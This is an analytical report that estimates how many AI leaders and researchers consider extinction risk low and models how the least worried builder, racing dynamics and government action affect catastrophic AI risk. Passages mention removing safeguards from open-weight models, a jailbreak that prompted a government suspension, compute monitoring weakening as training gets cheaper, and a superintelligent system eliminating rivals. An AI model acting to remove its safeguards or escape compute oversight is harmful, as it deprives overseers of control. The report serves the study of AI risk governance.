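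People at the same company can also disagree. OpenAI's chief scientist sounds more worried than its chief executive, so whether the company counts as unworried depends on whose view prevails.

LeCun doesn't add to the total, because his company, AMI Labs, is not one of the five.

### How the counts change with the threshold

The table shows how many people or teams would count as unworried if "low" meant a different probability. There are no data on technical staff, so their row uses the authors' shares.

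| Group | Size | Zero | Under 1% | Under 5% | Under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors reached in 2023 | 18,459 | At most 6,600 | | 7,800 | 11,400 |
| Technical staff, if their views match the authors' | 5,000–18,000 | At most 6,500 | | 2,100–7,600 | 3,100–11,200 |
| Leadership teams at the five leading developers | 5 | 0–1 | 0–3 | 0–3 | 1–3 |
| The same, plus six Chinese companies | 11 | 0–7 | 0–9 | 0–9 | 1–9 |

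The upper limit of 6,600 authors comes from Grace and colleagues, whose results show that at most 36% of respondents could have answered zero. The true number could be far smaller. Among the leaders, Altman and Hassabis have called the risk non-zero, which leaves Meta as the only one of the five companies whose leader could put it at zero. The minimum in the last column is one because Altman called the risk "very low", and few people would describe a 10% chance of human extinction that way.

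Raising the threshold from 5% to 10% adds about 3,700 authors but barely changes the number of leadership teams. A different definition of disaster could change that number more. If Amodei and Musk would both give less than a 5% chance to an extinction-level outcome, as distinct from the disasters they gave figures for, all five teams could belong in the low group.

The estimate for leadership teams ranges from none to three solely because it is unclear what the leaders who have given no number believe. Every headcount could be wrong by half without changing that range. A single figure from Altman, Hassabis or Zuckerberg would narrow it more than another survey of 18,000 authors. The estimate for technical staff depends about equally on two uncertain inputs. The plausible size of the group varies by a factor of almost four, and the plausible share with low estimates varies by a factor of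 three.

### Why so few researchers can build

The 7,800 authors greatly outnumber the unworried people who could build a frontier system, mainly because building one costs so much. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, or about $49 million a day. Some of that went to serving customers, but no university department could afford even one day of that spending.

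A single training run costs much less than this. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. If a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. The run would last a little over nine months on 10,000 chips and about three months on 30,000.

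Many large companies and most governments of rich countries could find $140 million. They wouldn't need to build a data centre either, because they could rent hardware. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If the cost of the final training run were the main obstacle, there would probably be dozens of frontier developers.

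Before the final run, a developer has to run many smaller experiments to find out which design and data will work, and it needs people who can interpret the results. Those people are expensive. The average Anthropic employee costs the company almost $1.3 million a year, and Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year, despite having been recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

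Know-how is also hard to obtain from outside. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. A company would have little reason to do this if its rivals needed only chips.

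The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations may also be too low for the best models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training. But a reply to the post points out that the claim covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, so the largest could have used more. A builder with $140 million might therefore get close to the frontier but remain behind it.

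### What could widen the pool

Better algorithms make a given level of capability cheaper to reach. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $140 million to train today would cost $23 million in a year and $4 million in two. Hundreds of universities and thousands of companies could afford $4 million.

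Smaller builders may not get the full benefit of algorithmic improvements. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. A sixfold gain at a frontier developer could then be only a two- or threefold gain at a laboratory with a thousandth of the computing power. The laboratory also has to learn about the improvement, which may be a trade secret.

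Cheaper training doesn't necessarily create more frontier developers, because the leaders use the same improvements to move further ahead. The number of organisations at the frontier could stay at five while the number able to match today's best models grows from five to fifty. Which number matters depends on how capable a system must be to cause an extinction-level outcome. If only systems far beyond today's could cause one, the leading companies will build them first, and their leaders' beliefs matter most. If systems only slightly better than today's could, many other organisations will be able to build them within a few years. If the authors' share of 42.2% applied to 50 such organisations, about 21 would have low estimates.

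The recent disclosure also makes a wider pool harder to monitor. backslashN calls it really bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on tracking large computing clusters. These proposals assume that training a dangerous model requires a cluster big enough for inspectors to find, an assumption that weakens as models need less computing power.

AI itself could make skilled staff less of a constraint. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. That figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. If a small team with AI assistants can do what once took a large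 one, a builder could need far fewer of the world's most expensive researchers.

The same assistance could instead keep the number of capable builders small, because the leading companies have better assistants than everyone else. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best public model. If such models do more and more of the research, outsiders limited to public models may fall further behind each year, even as training gets cheaper.

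Open-weight models could widen the pool most abruptly. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, change its behaviour or remove its safeguards without paying for the original training. The best of them come from China and are some months behind the best closed models. Adapting one is much easier than training a stronger one, so a professor who can do the first can't necessarily do the second. But if an open-weight model ever became dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, the need to judge the risk correctly would have spread within a few months from five or eleven leadership teams to thousands of people, including many of the 7,800.

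## How the least worried builder affects what gets built

Suppose that *n* builders form their views independently, and that each has a probability *q* of being unworried. The chance that all of them are worried is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one is unworried is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With five builders, the number of leading developers, that chance is 93% if *q* is 42%, the share of low estimates in ESPAI, and 41% if *q* is 10%.

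| Chance that each builder is unworried (*q*) | 5 builders | 11 builders | 50 builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |

Persuading most builders therefore achieves less than it seems to. The chance that at least one of five builders is unworried falls to 5% only when *q* falls to about 1%.

### Shared evidence and shared opinions

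Real developers don't form their views independently, because they hire each other's staff and see many of the same results. Suppose that safety tests are equally likely to be alarming or reassuring, and that each of five builders has a 10% chance of being unworried after alarming results and a 74% chance after reassuring ones. Each builder's overall chance of being unworried is still 42%, but the chance that at least one is unworried falls from 93% to 70%. If all five always agreed, it would be 42%.

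Agreement has a drawback when the shared view is wrong. In the same example, the chance that all five developers are unworried rises from about 1% to 11%, and then none of them would object. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

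The leaders of frontier developers share some opinions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agreed on how to regulate AI. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. But people can agree on testing and still disagree about the danger, so it is hard to tell how far below 93% the true figure lies.

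### The unilateralist's curse

An unworried builder causes harm only if the project really is harmful. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) calculate how often well-meaning people would go ahead with a harmful project by mistake. In their model, nobody knows the project's true value to the world, *V*. Each actor's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

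If *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, an actor goes ahead when their error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If five actors make independent errors, at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. With ten actors, the figure is 82%.

| True value of the project | One actor | At least one of 5 | At least one of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
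| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The actors in this model are neither selfish nor biased, and their average estimate is about right. But the actor with the most favourable estimate decides what happens, and that estimate tends to be further from the truth when there are more actors.

The curse matters most when a project is moderately bad and hard to judge, since hardly anyone misjudges a project worth −3. The effect depends on how harmful the project is compared with the typical error in judging it. ESPAI respondents' estimates of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome ranged from below 5% to above 50%. If much of that spread is error, even a very harmful AI project could be only one or two standard deviations below zero.

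Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported at most a few dozen rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought they "could do little harm". Many others could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

### Three ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone goes ahead. This can fail because people still disagree, or because the information is dangerous to spread. AI companies also have trade secrets to protect.

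Actors who can't talk to each other can still allow for the curse by asking what the project is probably worth if their own estimate is the most favourable. A sensible bidder at an auction similarly allows for the chance that the winner has overpaid. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and one of five actors favours it while four oppose it. If each has the 16% error rate from the example above, the chance that the project is good is less than 1%.

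The practical advice is to go ahead only if the project's estimated value is well above zero. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead with a project worth −1 from 50% to 9%. But it also raises the chance that nobody goes ahead with a project worth +1 from almost zero to 6%.

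This reasoning uses other people's restraint as evidence, which is difficult with AI because all five leading developers are already building it. Each may be doing so because the others are, so a developer could mistake its rivals' fear of losing for confidence that AI is safe. The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a related mistake. In 1939 he realised that uranium might allow an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

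The remaining remedy is for actors to keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. With five actors, even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would reduce the chance that the project worth −1 goes ahead from 58% to 16%, and a majority vote would reduce it to 3%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February could agree on safety guidelines.

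Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't carry out a project only because they thought it was a bad idea and so never developed the means. If worried researchers stay out of frontier development for that reason, a vote among frontier developers would be biased because it would leave out many likely opponents.

### What competition adds

The actors in the curse want what is best for everyone, whereas AI developers also want to beat each other. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how loosely to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which improves a player's chance of winning a contest. But if the loosest choice exceeds some unknown limit, everyone dies.

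Dying is worth −1 to each player, surviving without winning is worth 0, and winning is worth *π*, which can differ between players. A player with a *π* of 0.1 would accept a chance of catastrophe one percentage point higher in return for a chance of winning ten percentage points higher.

A player who is stricter than a rival gains nothing, because the rival's choice already sets the danger for everyone. The stricter player therefore relaxes its standard to match the rival's. In equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing their choice alone, all players choose the same level. The most reckless player, the one with the highest *π*, has the most to gain from going further. If that player would not gain by going past a level, neither would anyone else, so that player alone determines which levels are equilibria.

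However, extra players can make the outcome safer. The table shows the lowest chance of catastrophe in any equilibrium when *π* is 0.1 and the danger rises in proportion to looseness. A player whose technology is 10% stronger than a single rival's wins 57% of the time in the mild contest and 95% of the time in the fierce one.

| Players | Mild contest | Fierce contest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
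| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

These figures come from Polborn's full condition for an equilibrium. A shorter formula in his paper considers only tiny changes in restrictions and gives a steeper fall, to 2.6% for ten players in the mild contest. The figures fall under both because a player with many rivals is less likely to win by loosening restrictions slightly, but would still die if the technology killed everyone.

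The table shows the best case. It is also always an equilibrium for everyone to choose the loosest possible restrictions. If competition is fierce enough, that is the only equilibrium, even when all the players care far more about surviving than about winning.

Polborn's players agree about the danger and differ only in how much they value winning, and so in how much risk they will accept, but a low estimate of the risk has much the same effect. When the risk is small, a player who believes it is a fifth as large behaves roughly like one who values winning five times as much. If one of the five players in the mild contest had a *π* of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the lowest risk would rise from 4.7% to about 18%, and it would be no higher if all five did.

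*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) finds that extra builders usually increase the danger. In its model, teams of varying skill race to build AI, and each chooses how many precautions to take. Skill helps a team finish first, while precautions slow it down. Only the winning team's AI matters, and that AI is more likely to cause a disaster if the team took fewer precautions.

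Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, the largest possible difference in skill helps a team as much as dropping all precautions, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the teams consider a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, the chance falls to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

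The race can become more dangerous if the teams know their own skill, or everyone's. The 50% then rises to 67% and the 80% to 83%. The rule about extra teams has an exception when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. In that case the weakest teams take the most risks, and with more teams in the race the winner is less likely to be weak.

The two models differ mainly in whose shortcuts add to the danger. In the 2013 model, a team that drops a precaution adds to the danger only if it wins. Each team is less likely to win when there are more teams, so it has less reason to be careful. In Polborn's model, a player adds to the danger even if it loses, because everyone's technology is in use. Polborn's assumption fits today's market better, since several companies run frontier models at the same time. The 2013 assumption would fit better if the first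 superintelligent system eliminated all its rivals.

Polborn's result about extra players also assumes that the newcomers are no more reckless than the players already there. That may not last, because under the at-least-one formula, each newcomer raises the chance that someone is unusually reckless. Going from five players to ten reduces the risk in the mild contest from 4.7% to 3.4% if everyone has a *π* of 0.1, but the risk rises to about 13% if one of the newcomers has a *π* of 0.5.

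### When caution does the damage

The curse also applies when any one person can block a project. If five people can each veto a project whose true value is +1, at least one of them will wrongly block it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. Giving every worried developer a veto over AI could therefore deprive the world of large benefits if AI is safe.

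No AI company currently has a veto over the others, so the danger of excessive caution is smaller than the model suggests. But any developer can block a voluntary pause by continuing to build. If a pause were worth +1 and needed all five developers to agree, there would be the same 58% chance that it failed because at least one of them misjudged its value.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has usually been good for the world, citing Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis. It adds that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall, but suggest that its successes may be easier to remember than its failures. Past successes are also a weak guide here because none of the people in these examples could have caused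 human extinction by being wrong.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions usually keep the curse under control. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later testing is meant to catch them. He makes exceptions for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and thinks future AI fits all three.

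### What could stop an unworried builder

Fear of disaster might restrain rivals without outside help. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, becomes possible once the leader's technology gets ahead of safety research. The companies race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At risk levels in between, either racing or pausing can last.

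This result is more hopeful than that of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision. In the newer model, the companies can keep responding to each other, and a leader reduces the danger by pausing. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know how large the risk is. A company that wrongly believed it was low would have reason to race. They also find that pausing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new models for a time, because a company that cheats can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts.

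The unworried builder might also be the one that is behind. In the "Subversion" scenario in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. The weaker state worries less about losing control and races because it sees a chance to overtake the leader.

Building a frontier model takes many skilled people, and they could refuse to do the work. But if a company had 1,000 researchers and 42% were unworried, 420 would remain even if everyone else resigned. The resignations would slow the company down, and losing a few people who are hard to replace might delay it further, but it could probably continue.

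The 1,324 people who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement didn't threaten to stop working. Even if all of them developed models, they would make up between 7% and 26% of the staff who do that work at the leading companies.

Warning signs could change the minds of the unworried. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how a summer of unsettling advances brought AI companies closer to agreeing that a slowdown might soon be necessary. Altman, who called the odds of extinction "very low" the same week, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. Yet no company felt able to slow down alone. And if a warning reduced each builder's chance of being unworried from 42% to 10%, there would still be a 41% chance that at least one of five builders was unworried. Those who remained unworried would probably be the least likely to respond to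 the next warning.

### Government intervention

Governments can overrule a company's decision to release an AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the ninth wave of LEAP, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Some who expected an early restriction pointed to the powers that the EU's AI Act would provide from August 2026. Others expected companies to restrain themselves enough that governments wouldn't need to act until later.

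On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the company had released both that Tuesday. To comply, Anthropic had to switch the models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

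Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. It objected that the technique revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process was fair and open. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

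The order doesn't count towards the LEAP forecast because it came after the models' release. The government moved closer to what the forecasters had in mind later in June, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request. McNeal (2026) writes in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". Stanciuc (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked Congress in September to make evaluation before release mandatory.

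These events show that a government can, within hours, stop a company from offering a model. They are weaker evidence that it would stop an unworried builder from creating a dangerous model. Officials were worried about misuse by hostile users and restricted access to finished models. A company could obey such an order and still train a more powerful system for its own use. The LEAP forecast has a similar limit, because a restriction on a single release would make it come true.

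National rules also leave the choice with several governments. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if everyone defers to national law, the country that views a project most favourably is the most likely to allow it. But if the American and Chinese governments controlled the five leading developers and the six Chinese companies some months behind them, only two governments would need persuading, rather than 11 companies. If each government had a 42% chance of being unworried, the chance that at least one was unworried would be 66%, compared with over 99% for 11 independent companies.

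### Why building need not mean catastrophe

None of these models can establish that AI is dangerous. The 58% figure in the unilateralist's curse is the chance that somebody goes ahead with a project already assumed to be harmful. If the project's true value were +1, the least worried actor would be right to go ahead. Polborn likewise allows that even the most reckless choice may turn out to be safe, just as nuclear weapons much larger than the first ones never ignited the atmosphere.

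The chance of catastrophe is the chance that someone builds a powerful system multiplied by the chance that the system, once built, causes a catastrophe. If someone is 93% likely to build it and it would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is just under 1%. If someone is only 41% likely to build it but it would have a 20% chance of causing one, the total is about 8%. Even in LEAP's rapid scenario, where someone does build such a system, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

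Five companies are already building frontier AI, so for now the least worried builder makes little difference to whether anyone does. That builder would matter more if the others wanted to stop, or if competing with a less careful company led them to skip precautions they would otherwise take.
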